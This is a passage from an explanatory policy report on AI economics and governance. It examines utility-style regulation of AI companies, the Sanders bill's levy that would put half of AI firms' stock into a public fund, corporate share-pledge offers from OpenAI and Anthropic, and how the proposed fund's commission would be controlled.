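| Operating cost | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Depreciation | $20 billion | $33.3 billion |
| Return on the capital base | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Allowed revenue | $60 billion | $73.3 billion |

These figures are for the first year. If the company bought no more chips and depreciated the ones it had over five years, its rate base would fall to $80 billion in the second year and its allowed revenue to $58 billion. A growing company would keep buying chips, so its revenue would stay higher.

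A power station can run for forty years, so misjudging its life by two years hardly affects bills, but here the same mistake changes the bill by $13 billion. Newer chips may also make an AI chip too expensive to run while it still works. If the regulator assumed the chips would last five years and they became worthless after three, the company would still have $40 billion to recover. Either customers would keep paying for the chips or shareholders would take the loss.

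The regulator then has to turn revenue into a price, which requires a forecast of demand. If the company expects to sell 30 quadrillion tokens, $60 billion in revenue works out at $2 per million tokens. A new use for AI could make that forecast badly wrong within months. Prices also fell by roughly half each year, based on the OECD's measurements. At that rate, a fair price set in January would be about twice the going rate by December. An American power company's price review often takes most of a year, so a similar process for AI could keep prices high even if the regulator meant to keep them down.

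Goldstein and Salib go further and argue that utility regulation would be a disaster for AI even if it were a natural monopoly. Because nobody can predict which research will work, they want many companies to make large bets, most of which will fail. A regulator with one approved supplier would have to judge in advance which bets customers should pay for. They also draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, in which innovation is fastest when competition is strong enough to make companies improve but not so strong that they can't profit from improving.

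This is a good argument against price controls on frontier models, but it is weaker against the rest of utility law. Sitaraman describes a set of tools that regulators can use separately, and a non-discrimination rule doesn't require a single supplier or an approved price. Narechania and Sitaraman think such rules can speed up innovation, and give the internet as an example. Companies that carried internet traffic had to treat websites and applications alike, which let new ones start without making a deal with a telephone company.

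### Why a regulated company might overbuild

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described a problem with paying companies a return on their capital. If the allowed return is higher than the company's cost of capital, which is the return investors require, every extra dollar of equipment makes shareholders better off. The company then has a reason to use more equipment than it needs, which economists call the Averch–Johnson effect.

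Suppose the AI company can raise money at 7 percent, the regulator allows it a 10 percent return, and it buys another $20 billion of chips that it doesn't need. Shareholders gain 3 percent of $20 billion, or $600 million a year, beyond the return they required. In the first year, customers pay $6 billion for the unneeded chips, made up of $4 billion for depreciation and $2 billion for the return. If the regulator allowed exactly 7 percent, shareholders would gain nothing from the extra chips, and below 7 percent the company would try to build too little.

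Groundwork Collaborative's *Gridlocked* (2026), a report advocating publicly owned power, blames this kind of incentive for rising electricity bills. US utilities requested a record $31 billion in price increases in 2025. That figure doesn't show how much of the spending was wasteful, because data centres do need new power plants and lines. Statistical studies of American power companies in the 1970s disagreed about whether the effect existed in practice.

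Regulators can refuse to let a company charge for equipment that it didn't need. Judging what was needed is hard with a power station, and harder with a training run that might have produced a breakthrough. Regulators can also cap the price for several years and let the company keep whatever it saves, as Britain did with its telephone company in the 1980s. A cap removes much of the incentive to overbuild, but it brings back the difficulty of predicting AI prices years ahead.

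Unregulated companies may be overbuilding too. The five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend about $660 billion in 2026, according to the OECD. If half the new data centres prove useless, most of the loss will fall on shareholders and lenders. Under rate-of-return regulation, much of it could fall on customers, who would be unable to switch to another supplier.

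### Serving everyone and refusing some

An electricity company doesn't ask what its customers will use the power for. AI companies refuse some requests, such as for help making a biological weapon, and close the accounts of people who keep trying. A duty to serve without exceptions would make both practices illegal.

Utility duties have usually had exceptions, though. A railway that had to carry everyone's goods could still refuse a badly packed crate of explosives. Non-discrimination means treating similar customers alike, so an AI company could refuse to help make a pathogen as long as it refused everyone.

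The public-utility model is harder to apply when safety depends on who the customer is. A model that finds security flaws is useful both to a company that wants to fix them and to a thief who wants to exploit them, and the two may type the same request. Narechania and Sitaraman mention licensing users as one way to keep powerful systems away from dangerous people, but admit that licensing could raise barriers for newcomers. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models can favour large companies in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. A small security firm might lose its customers simply because it wasn't given access.

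A regulator could require companies to publish their criteria, apply them to their own products and let rejected customers appeal. If Lantern's supplier refused it a new model because of risks to children, the supplier couldn't put the same model in its own tutor. Some existing restrictions would be hard to defend on safety grounds. For example, OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, as Tan and colleagues note. OpenAI might give a commercial reason for this, that it would invest less if competitors could copy its work.

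The government is also a customer, so a duty to serve every customer might have taken away Anthropic's right to refuse the Pentagon's demands. The law would need an exception to let AI companies turn down work on mass surveillance, and the officials drafting it might want the surveillance themselves.

A duty to serve can also mean a duty to reach people who would otherwise go without. In *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) want political leaders to include fair and universal access in their AI plans. In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) point out that the European Union's AI Act contains no right of access. They expect energy shortages to make companies ration AI, and want the law to protect access before that happens. Their estimate of future demand assumes that about 1.5 billion phone users each make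 60 requests a second at peak times, which is hard to believe.

Basic access to AI is widespread for now. ChatGPT alone had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, many of whom pay nothing. But the free versions fall short of the best models, which can cost a great deal to run. If the law guaranteed everyone the best models, taxpayers or other customers would have to pay for those who couldn't, as telephone customers have long subsidized service in remote areas.

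### What public power shows

The state can also own the utility. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, in 1933 to control floods and bring electricity to a poor region where few farms had it. It now supplies about ten million people, mostly by selling power to local utilities. Around 2,000 American towns, cities and districts own utilities. Rural cooperatives belong to their customers, who elect the boards.

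Franklin Roosevelt wanted public power to be a yardstick, so that people could see whether private companies were overcharging them. In the data that utilities report to the federal government, households with publicly owned suppliers have generally paid less than those with investor-owned ones, and have spent less time without power on average.

Not all of that comes from better management. Public utilities pay no federal income tax, can borrow cheaply through tax-exempt bonds, and have priority for low-cost power from federal dams. Many also serve compact towns, where lines are shorter and easier to repair. The purchase price also matters. In 1998, New York State's Long Island Power Authority took over a private utility's network, along with billions of dollars of debt from a nuclear plant that never entered commercial service. Its customers have paid some of the highest prices in the country.

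Under the pricing formula, if a public owner borrowed the AI company's $100 billion at 4 percent and took no profit, the first-year bill would be $54 billion ($30 billion + $20 billion + $4 billion) instead of $60 billion. The public would also take on the risk that private investors had been charging for. If the public company's running costs were 20 percent higher, they would rise from $30 billion to $36 billion and cancel the entire saving.

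Public ownership hasn't prevented overbuilding either. In the 1960s and 1970s the TVA planned 17 nuclear reactors because it expected demand to keep rising quickly. Demand slowed, the TVA finished only seven, and customers paid for reactors that never produced electricity. Its managers had misjudged demand. The Averch–Johnson effect doesn't explain the mistake, because the TVA had no shareholders to enrich. AI demand is much harder to forecast than electricity demand was. Public utilities that pollute can also be harder for other agencies to discipline than private ones.

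### Public AI beside the frontier

A public option for AI could be a model, a data centre or both. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released a model called Apertus, along with its training data and methods. A hospital or court can therefore check what went into Apertus, which it can't do with Claude or Gemini, but Apertus doesn't perform as well as they do.

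Money is part of the reason. Several European countries have used public supercomputers to train models in their own languages. Tan and colleagues say these projects brought real improvements for those languages but divided the available computing power too finely for any of them to produce a frontier model. European projects have since moved towards shared multilingual models. *Public AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, accepts that most national efforts can't compete at the frontier and recommends that they concentrate on public needs, such as good data for neglected languages and small models for public services.

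Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the European Commission's next, bigger step is a plan for seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, costing about €30 billion. That is roughly a twentieth of what the five largest US technology companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. The centres would give researchers and start-ups computers they couldn't otherwise afford, and might be able to train a strong model if they worked together. But the plan depends on private investors as well as public money, and the centres will probably buy most of their chips from Nvidia.

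American efforts have been smaller and have depended even more on private companies. Sitaraman and Pascal criticize the National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot that gives researchers access to computing power, for relying on AI companies to contribute some of it. They want the government to own data centres and hire its own experts. Even if the public never used the resulting system, officials could turn to it when a contractor raised prices or withdrew a service. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a state developer would succeed, because private companies already have enormous amounts of money and are competing for the same few researchers.

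A financial crash could make public computing cheaper. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* proposes turning data centres that fail in a crash into a public cloud. The buildings and power connections could be bargains, but the chips might not be, since a two-year-old chip with a three-year life has only a year left.

A public cloud wouldn't need its own frontier model to be useful. Many municipal utilities own the local wires and buy their electricity from somebody else, and a public cloud could run open-weight models trained by others. Tan and colleagues want public money to go to this kind of work because a published model is useless to anyone who can't afford the computers to run it. If the cloud charged only its costs, Lantern could use it for routine lessons, and private companies would find it harder to overcharge for similar work. They could still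 charge what they liked for anything that only the newest models could do.

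## How would a public fund get its shares, and what would citizens receive?

A public cloud would give people a service, while a public fund would give them a claim on AI companies' profits. The fund would first have to acquire shares. Schena (2026) describes a sovereign wealth fund as a government-run fund that invests surplus state revenue. Norway, for example, buys foreign shares at market prices with oil money. The US government runs a deficit, so it has no surplus to invest. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute says Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources they already owned or controlled, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. An American AI fund would have to borrow money to buy shares, take them by law or accept them as gifts. Sanders proposes taking them through a tax payable in shares, and OpenAI has discussed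 giving some away.

### Which companies the Sanders bill covers

The bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026 works through the tax code. It puts an excise tax on AI businesses, which they must pay in their own stock. A company owes the tax if it and its affiliates take in more than $200 million a year from activities related to any of the following:

- **Data centres** that develop or run AI models at scale, or that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI.
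- **Computing equipment**, including chips, computers, networking gear and storage, for those data centres or for training or running AI at scale.
- **AI models** that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train. Developing, distributing or selling one all count.
- **Advanced robotics**, meaning machines that use AI to do commercial or industrial work at least partly without direct human control.

Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion calculations a second, would reach 10²⁵ calculations in about 12 days. The frontier companies passed that mark years ago. The Treasury would adjust the threshold every year as training methods became more efficient.

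This covers many more companies than the handful Sanders usually talks about. Nvidia would owe half its stock, and so might a manufacturer of self-driving tractors. Lantern, the invented tutoring company, might also owe the tax if it grew large enough, because it sells lessons that run on another company's model and the bill doesn't define "distribution". The definition of a covered company isn't limited to American companies, although the US government would struggle to make TSMC issue shares in Taiwan.

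The tax has no sliding scale, so a company with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing and one with $201 million would owe half its stock. OpenAI's revenue was already more than a hundred times the threshold in March. Businesses that spend more than about $30 million a year on AI products would have to tell the Treasury who their suppliers are, to help it find the companies that owe the tax.

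### Doubling the number of shares

A company would pay by creating new shares and giving them to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of all its stock. For a company with *N* shares to give the public a fraction *s* of the enlarged total, it must issue

new shares = *N* × *s* / (1 − *s*)

At 50 percent, Lantern would issue 100 new shares on top of its existing 100. An investor with 10 shares would keep all 10, but their stake would fall from 10 percent to 5 because there would now be 200 shares in total.

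When Cleo bought new shares in Lantern, her $250 went into the company and made up for the dilution. The Treasury would pay nothing for its shares. If Lantern was worth $1,000 before the levy and the levy didn't change that, each share would fall from $10 to $5 and the investor would lose $50. Pension funds and index funds would lose half the value of their shares in the same way.

The government would never seize anybody's existing shares, which may help the bill in court, but shareholders would be no better off than if it had seized half of them. The bill overrides any limit a company's charter sets on new shares and any requirement that shareholders approve them. A further levy on later share issues would keep the public's half from shrinking.

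If a company handed over too little, the penalty calculation would start by refiguring the levy at 60 percent. For Lantern, that would mean 150 new shares instead of 100. A company that moved its headquarters abroad on paper would generally still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half the stock. It would also count if its management and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income stayed in the United States.

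The Treasury would receive half of every class of a company's stock. Anthropic, for example, has five classes, some of which carry votes but no claim on profits. The Treasury would get half the Class A and Class N stock, which would entitle it to half of any dividend. It would also get half the Class T stock, which now belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and a newly created duplicate of the founders' single Class F share.

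### Ninety days to split a company

A half stake in Alphabet would include half of its search and advertising business. Sanders wants only the AI part, so the bill would make companies separate their AI businesses from everything else within 90 days, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission. The levy would apply only to the separated AI company.

The AI company would have to separate completely from other kinds of business. It could not run one, lend to one, own shares in one, share a director with one or enter a joint venture with one. Amazon would have to separate its AI data centres from its retail business, and SpaceX would have to undo its merger with xAI.

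Ninety days is very short. AT&T took two years to give up its local telephone companies, from its agreement in January 1982 until January 1984. AI would also be harder to separate than local telephone lines, because Google uses its models inside its search engine, email and advertising system. Somebody would have to decide whether an AI answer at the top of the search results belonged to the AI company or the search company.

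The bill is unclear about what happens if a company misses the deadline. One passage postpones the tax until the separation is complete. Another imposes the tax when the deadline arrives, if that comes sooner, but the tax would fall on the separated company, which might not exist yet.

Another rule would prevent any organisation in a different business from holding an AI company. Taken literally, it would stop Amazon, which also sells groceries, from keeping its stake in Anthropic, and would even stop an insurance company from owning Anthropic shares. Sanders probably meant to ban only controlling owners, but the bill doesn't define "held".

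### What OpenAI has offered

OpenAI first proposed a Public Wealth Fund in a few paragraphs of *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a policy paper first published in April 2026 that calls its proposals "intentionally early and exploratory". The fund would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings, whether or not they have other investments. The Decoder reported that it would hold a broad range of long-term assets, including shares in AI companies and in companies in other sectors. It could pay its returns directly to citizens. The paper did not settle where the fund's money would come from.

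OpenAI had also been talking to White House officials for more than a year about donating a stake of between 1 and 5 percent in the company, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. The talks became widely known on 2 July, when the Financial Times reported the 5 percent figure. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5 percent was worth about $42.6 billion, as The Next Web calculated in *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026).

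If OpenAI created new shares for the gift, it would need about 5.3 for every 100 existing ones, and an investor with 10 percent of the company would end up with 9.5 percent. If the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, gave away some of its shares instead, only its own stake would shrink. The reports don't make clear which option OpenAI had in mind.

A gift of OpenAI stock also fits poorly with the fund in the April paper, which would invest across the economy. A fund that started with OpenAI shares would depend on one company until it sold some of them or other companies gave shares too.

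OpenAI proposed that other AI companies donate similar stakes, and The Next Web named Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible participants. None of them has publicly agreed. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. Microsoft and Meta had shown little interest in June, eWeek reported in *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*.

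Fortune (2026) reported that to accept the gift, the administration would probably need Congress to let it hold shares in private companies, or would have to use an existing or new organisation linked to the government. Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but DeHaven points out that no formal fund exists and that an executive order can't create one.

In July, a person familiar with the talks described them as very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced $1 million in grants for 14 research projects, but no donation of shares. One of the projects will compare public funds with employee ownership and other ways of sharing capital. By early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the administration had announced a deal.

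OpenAI may still gain from having offered 5 percent of its stock, since the offer could help it avoid losing half. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, doubts that this will work. According to The Next Web, he expects the frontier companies to be fully nationalised whichever plan comes first.

### What Anthropic has offered

The findings in the Sanders bill list Anthropic as a supporter of a public AI fund, which overstates what the company wrote. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) collected nine groups of policy ideas from economists and other outside experts. National funds with stakes in AI were among the ideas for a future with dramatic job losses, and Anthropic said the list didn't necessarily represent its own positions. The findings also cite Elon Musk, but he had proposed government cheques, which don't require a fund.

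Anthropic has since moved a little closer to the idea. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended different policies for different levels of unemployment. If unemployment reached about 5 percent, more people would get the investment accounts that some governments already give their citizens, and those accounts could hold stakes in AI companies. The document includes public funds and other ways of sharing equity only as possibilities for a time of unprecedented unemployment.

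In October, Anthropic promised shares to a fund that it would own itself, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The fund would start with 5 percent of the company (Rao, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, 2026). The board could add another 2 percent each time the company's value rose by 50 percent above a baseline that Anthropic had not disclosed (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*, 2026).

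The fund could make grants to charities or pay selected groups directly, such as workers displaced by AI. Anthropic had not named any recipients or said who would oversee the fund, and the plan still needed stockholders' approval on 21 October. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that payments outside ordinary charity could make it harder to judge how much the public benefited.

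The fund may do a lot of good, but it isn't public ownership, because citizens would have no right to its money, just as they have no right to the OpenAI Foundation's grants. Musk urged Anthropic to give the shares to the public and pledged SpaceX stock to every American child. Anthropic did not answer when asked whether its shares would go directly to Americans (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026, *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans*).

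### From $7 trillion to $1,000

Sanders's plan would produce by far the largest fund. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that it would be worth about $7 trillion at June's share prices. Half of OpenAI would have contributed only about $426 billion, or 6 percent, so much of the value must come from companies such as chip makers and cloud providers. If the courts agreed with Somin that the government must pay for the stock, the cost would roughly equal a year of federal spending.

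Sanders's office suggests paying out 5 percent a year. On $7 trillion, that is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million Americans.

The bill doesn't guarantee anyone that payment. Under the bill, 5 percent of the fund's average market value, minus the cost of running it, is only "authorized to be appropriated". An authorisation permits spending, but a separate appropriation provides the money, and Congress could appropriate all, part or none of that amount. The bill also lets Congress spend the money on health care, education, housing or the environment. If half went to public services, the cheque would be about $510.

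Even if Congress voted for the full $350 billion, the fund might not have that much cash. It would own shares, and the bill provides that no payout "shall require the sale" of them. The bill doesn't forbid voluntary sales, but without them the fund's cash would come mainly from dividends.

For the fund to receive $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would get the other half. The companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, paid a total of about $630 billion in dividends in 2024.

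AI companies pay much less than that. Nvidia earned about $73 billion in the year to January 2025 and paid less than $1 billion in dividends. Alphabet and Meta began paying dividends only in 2024, and their 2025 dividends were well under 1 percent of their market value. Those two companies' dividends come mostly from advertising profits, and the bill's separation rule would leave the advertising businesses outside the fund.

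The newer companies have even less to spare. Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's filing that its cash flow was $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and that it had committed to about $800 billion of computing power. If it had paid out the entire $3.9 billion, a fund with half the stock would have received less than $6 per American.

The next table shows the yearly payment per person at different payout rates, before subtracting the fund's running costs. The second row assumes that every company in Sanders's estimate gave 5 percent of its stock instead of 50.

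| Fund | Value | Pays out 5% | Pays out 1% | Pays out 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $1,023 | $205 | $102 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $102 | $20 | $10 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $6.23 | $1.25 | $0.62 |
| 1% of OpenAI | $8.5 billion | $1.25 | $0.25 | $0.12 |

The figures in the last column are probably closest to what a fund could have paid from dividends in 2026, though even they may be too high for OpenAI, which is still raising money from investors. A gift of 5 percent of OpenAI's shares would be worth about $125 per person if the government sold them all at once, or about $183 at the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in November.

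### Ways to raise more cash

The fund's representatives on company boards could push for higher dividends. But this would make little sense while a company was raising money to build data centres, because it would have to replace whatever it paid out by borrowing or selling new shares.

The fund could also sell shares. If it sold 5 percent of them every year, the price of the rest would have to rise by about 5.3 percent a year for the fund to keep its value. That isn't an unusual return for shares, but the public's percentage of each company would still shrink. The fund would also have to sell nearly four times as much stock every year as investors bought in Anthropic's November listing, which was about $93.5 billion according to EconoTimes. Sales on that scale could push prices down, especially if investors knew they were coming.

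The fund would find it easier to sell shares to companies that were buying back their own, as in Baker's design. Nvidia spent more than $30 billion on buybacks in the year to January 2025, far more than it paid in dividends. Such sales would raise a useful amount of money for the fund, but far less than $350 billion.

The amount Congress could appropriate would also depend on the value of the fund's shares, which can rise without bringing in any cash. The Treasury could value an unlisted company using the share price from its latest funding round. If OpenAI's value rose from $852 billion to $1.25 trillion, half its stock would gain about $199 billion, and the authorised payout would rise by about $10 billion a year, even though the fund had received no extra cash.

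Share prices can also fall. If the companies lost half their value, so would the fund, and the payment would drop from about $1,020 to $510. A family of four that had come to count on $4,000 would get $2,000. The bill averages market values over a single year, so a crash would soon shrink people's cheques. Sanders's office says that the companies would bear any losses and the government wouldn't. Taxpayers wouldn't lose money on the purchase, because they would have paid nothing for the shares, but their payments would still fall.

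The $1,000 also leaves out what some people would lose. Each American's part of a $7 trillion fund would be worth about $20,500 on paper. Someone who already owned $41,000 of stock in the covered companies, perhaps through a pension, would lose about $20,500 to dilution and break even. People who owned less would gain, and most Americans probably own much less. But the shares in a pension belong to the person who saved for it, while payments from the fund would depend on Congress each year.

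### The June poll

The Sanders plan did well in at least one poll. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey, conducted from 18 to 29 June 2026, of 1,690 American adults. Verasight, a survey company, published the results itself and named no outside client.

It asked a random part of the sample about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to "a fund owned by the American public", and 69 percent supported it. The other respondents were told that Sanders had proposed it, and 64 percent supported it. Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* reports that strong support was three points higher when the question named him.

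| | Without Sanders's name | With Sanders's name |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 69% | 64% |
| Republicans | 59% | 48% |

In the version without his name, 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of independents also supported the plan. Verasight gives a margin of error of 2.8 points for the full sample. If about half the respondents saw each version, the margin for each figure is closer to 4 points, so the five-point drop could be due to chance. The drop among Republicans is larger but is based on fewer respondents. Either way, well over half of the full sample supported the plan.

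It is less clear what people thought they were supporting. The question that named Sanders didn't mention that existing shareholders would lose half their holdings, that companies would have to split up or that Congress would decide whether to pay anyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, notes that a survey's wording can affect its results, and lists objections about property rights and lost investment. Support might be lower if people heard those objections first, or higher if they heard about the $1,000.

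The question also didn't specify who would manage the fund. Elsewhere in the survey, 49 percent wanted the US government to have the final say when it disagreed with an AI company about safety, and 15 percent preferred the company. But only 30 percent trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe, while 14 percent trusted Anthropic more.

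## Who would control a public fund's votes?

Under Sanders's bill in the U.S. Senate, a seven-member commission would vote all of the fund's shares on the public's behalf and choose people to sit on the companies' boards. The bill calls this group the Independent Commission for Democratic AI and puts it inside the Treasury Department.

### From voters to the boardroom

A voter's influence on an AI company would have to pass through several sets of hands:

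1. Voters elect the President, senators and members of the House.
2. The majority party's senators choose the Senate majority leader, and the House elects its Speaker. These two leaders draw up lists of candidates for the commission.
3. The President nominates one person from each list, and the Senate confirms or rejects the nominee.
4. The commissioners vote the fund's shares and pick its representatives on company boards.
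5. Each company's board hires a chief executive, who makes most of the day-to-day decisions.

The majority leader writes four lists, one each for the commission's chair, a labour representative, an AI expert and a representative of public safety or national security. The Speaker writes three, one each for the vice-chair, someone who has managed a pension fund or something similar, and a privacy expert. No more than four commissioners may belong to the same party. Each serves five years, and the President may dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office.

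The bill tries to limit AI companies' financial influence over the commissioners. Commissioners can't own shares in a covered company, can't have worked for one in the two years before their appointment, and can't take a job with one for five years after they leave. None of these rules applies to the fund's representatives on company boards, who only have to be "qualified". If the levy covered 50 companies with ten directors each, half the seats would be 250 jobs, all filled without a Senate vote.

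The chair would have more power than the other commissioners. The chair would hire and dismiss staff outside the usual civil-service rules, although the commission must confirm the executive director. The bill pays commissioners by the day, at a rate equivalent to just under $200,000 a year, which suggests that some of them would work part-time. The fund would cover the commission's costs, giving the commission some protection if Congress wanted to cut its budget.

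### Which party would be in charge?

Four lists are enough for a majority of the commission, and the Senate also confirms all seven members. The party that controls the Senate would therefore have an advantage even if it controlled nothing else.

| Who holds power | Who writes the lists | Likely majority on the commission |
|---|---|---|
| Party A holds the presidency, Senate and House | A writes all seven | A |
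| A holds the presidency and Senate, B holds the House | A writes four, B writes three | A, by one seat |
| A holds the presidency and House, B holds the Senate | B writes four, A writes three | B, by one seat |
| A holds the presidency, B holds the Senate and House | B writes all seven | B, if the President nominates from the lists |

The limit of four commissioners per party would do little to restrain a party that wrote every list. It applies only to formal members, so the party could fill four seats with its own members and the other three with independents who agree with them. Sanders, for example, is an independent who usually votes with the Democrats. The President could pick their preferred name from each list, but the bill sets no minimum length, so a leader could submit only one name.

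*What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, including at least 54 Senate seats. Trump would almost certainly veto the Sanders bill, but if it became law in 2027, Democratic leaders would write all seven lists, and a Republican President would have 30 days to nominate somebody from each. The bill doesn't provide for what happens if he refuses. Presidents have often treated lists like these as advice, arguing that the Constitution gives only them the power to nominate.

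The leaders could cause delay too, because the bill sets no deadline for submitting their lists. It also sets no quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to count. If the Senate had confirmed only two commissioners, a court might have to decide whether those two could vote half of Nvidia's stock.

The bill also does not stagger the commissioners' terms. If the first seven took office together, their terms would all end five years later, and the party that controlled the Senate then could reshape the whole commission at once.

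### Can the President fire the commissioners?

Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), struck down a removal rule with identical wording. Rebecca Slaughter was a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump fired her and the other remaining Democrat in March 2025. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but didn't accuse them of neglect or malfeasance. Slaughter sued and lost, six to three.

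The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, who needs officials to help carry out the laws. The President answers to voters for what those officials do, and so must be able to dismiss them. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. The majority considered these all uses of executive power, so it held that Congress can't protect FTC commissioners from dismissal. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that had upheld this protection and that Congress had relied on when it created dozens of similar agencies.

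Sanders's commission might fall outside this ruling if it exercised no executive power. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) thinks courts may treat agencies with narrower functions differently. The commission would vote shares, as pension funds do, and would not write rules, hear cases or sue anyone.

The argument against the commissioners' protection from removal seems stronger. The commission would sit inside an executive department, manage trillions of dollars of federal property, and use its votes to pursue goals set by Congress, even if other shareholders objected. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, an agency uses executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. Making Nvidia protect workers at its shareholders' expense fits that description fairly well, so courts would probably strike down the commissioners' protection.

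The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld its governors' protection by five votes to four. Bearer-Friend and Polcz wanted to model their commission on the Federal Reserve, but the exception rests on a long American tradition of keeping monetary policy away from the President. As the law firm Jones Day (2026) explains, the Court added that Congress may not give the Federal Reserve regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy. Voting OpenAI's shares has nothing to do with interest rates, so Congress probably couldn't use the exception by copying the Federal Reserve's structure or by giving it the shares.

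The commission itself would probably survive. In similar cases the Court has struck down the removal rule and left the agency in place, although Justice Neil Gorsuch has questioned whether that is always right. The President could then fire commissioners over how they voted.

However, firing commissioners is easier than replacing them. In the 2027 example, Trump could dismiss four Democratic commissioners, but their successors would have to come from Democratic leaders' lists. He could empty the commission or frighten its members, but he couldn't fill it with people of his own choosing. That could change if the courts also struck down the list requirement. The opinion in *Slaughter* warns Congress against saddling a President with officials he can't work with, and a binding list comes close to doing that.

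Congress still has other ways to limit a President's influence. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) mentions Senate confirmation, quorums and supermajority votes. Suppose the fund could cast a vote only if five of the seven commissioners agreed. No party can have more than four seats, so the largest party would need support from at least one commissioner from outside it. By firing three commissioners, a President could stop the fund from voting, since only four would remain, but couldn't take it over.

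### What half the votes can do

Suppose the levy gave the public fund 100 shares in Lantern, alongside Ana's 60 and Ben's 40. Most shareholder decisions need more than half the votes. If Ana and Ben both oppose the fund, the result is 100 to 100 and the motion fails. The fund can therefore block a merger or a change to Lantern's charter, but it can't approve either alone.

But the fund needs very little help to win. If Ben sides with it, they win by 140 votes to 60. Private shareholders in large companies also never all vote. If a company has 1,000 public shares and 1,000 private ones, and the owners of 900 private shares vote, the fund has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes cast, or about 53 percent. At a company with a huge number of small shareholders, such as Nvidia, the commission could usually elect the directors it wanted.

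Deadlock is more likely when a few people hold the private half. Suppose Ana and Ben nominate three candidates for Lantern's board and the fund nominates three others. Each candidate gets 100 votes, so nobody wins, and under Delaware law the existing directors stay in office. If the tie lasts, a court can step in. In 2015 a Delaware judge ordered the sale of TransPerfect, a profitable translation company, because its two founders couldn't agree and neither side had more than half the shares.

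Anthropic could end up in the same position. The fund would hold half the Class T stock, which elects four of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose job is to make Anthropic benefit the public, would hold the other half. If they disagreed, the vote would be tied and the directors the Trust had already chosen would stay.

The fund could also cause trouble by taking no part in shareholders' meetings. Under Delaware's default rule, a meeting is valid only if holders of a majority of the shares take part. If the commission had no working members, the private half of the shares would fall just short of the required majority, unless the company had adopted a lower threshold.

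Shareholders usually vote on directors, mergers and charter changes, but have no vote on whether to release a model. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reported that the commission would block decisions that hurt Americans. It would mostly have to do this through its directors. If the fund holds five of ten board seats and its directors oppose a release that the other five support, the outcome depends on company policy. If the board must approve each release, the tie blocks it. If the chief executive can release models without board approval, a motion to stop the release fails on the same tie. A fund with half the seats would therefore need to know which decisions require board approval.

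### Five goals and one hard decision

The bill tells the commission to promote five goals and doesn't rank them:

- worker welfare
- public safety
- fair competition among AI companies
- environmental sustainability
- financial solvency

The commission must consult the Secretary of Labor, whom the President can dismiss. The fund's directors must pursue the same goals. Under the bill, pursuing them is consistent with the directors' legal duties even when it hurts the company or its other shareholders financially. Nobody can sue a director or overturn a board's decision for advancing those goals.

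This goes further than the law on public benefit corporations, which still requires directors to weigh shareholders' interests. If Lantern's board kept a hundred unneeded employees for worker welfare, Ben's dividends would shrink and he couldn't sue. *An End to AI Competition*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, interprets the protection as also covering private directors who vote with the government's. Citizens couldn't sue under the clause either if a public director ignored all five goals. They would have to hope that the commission chose somebody else.

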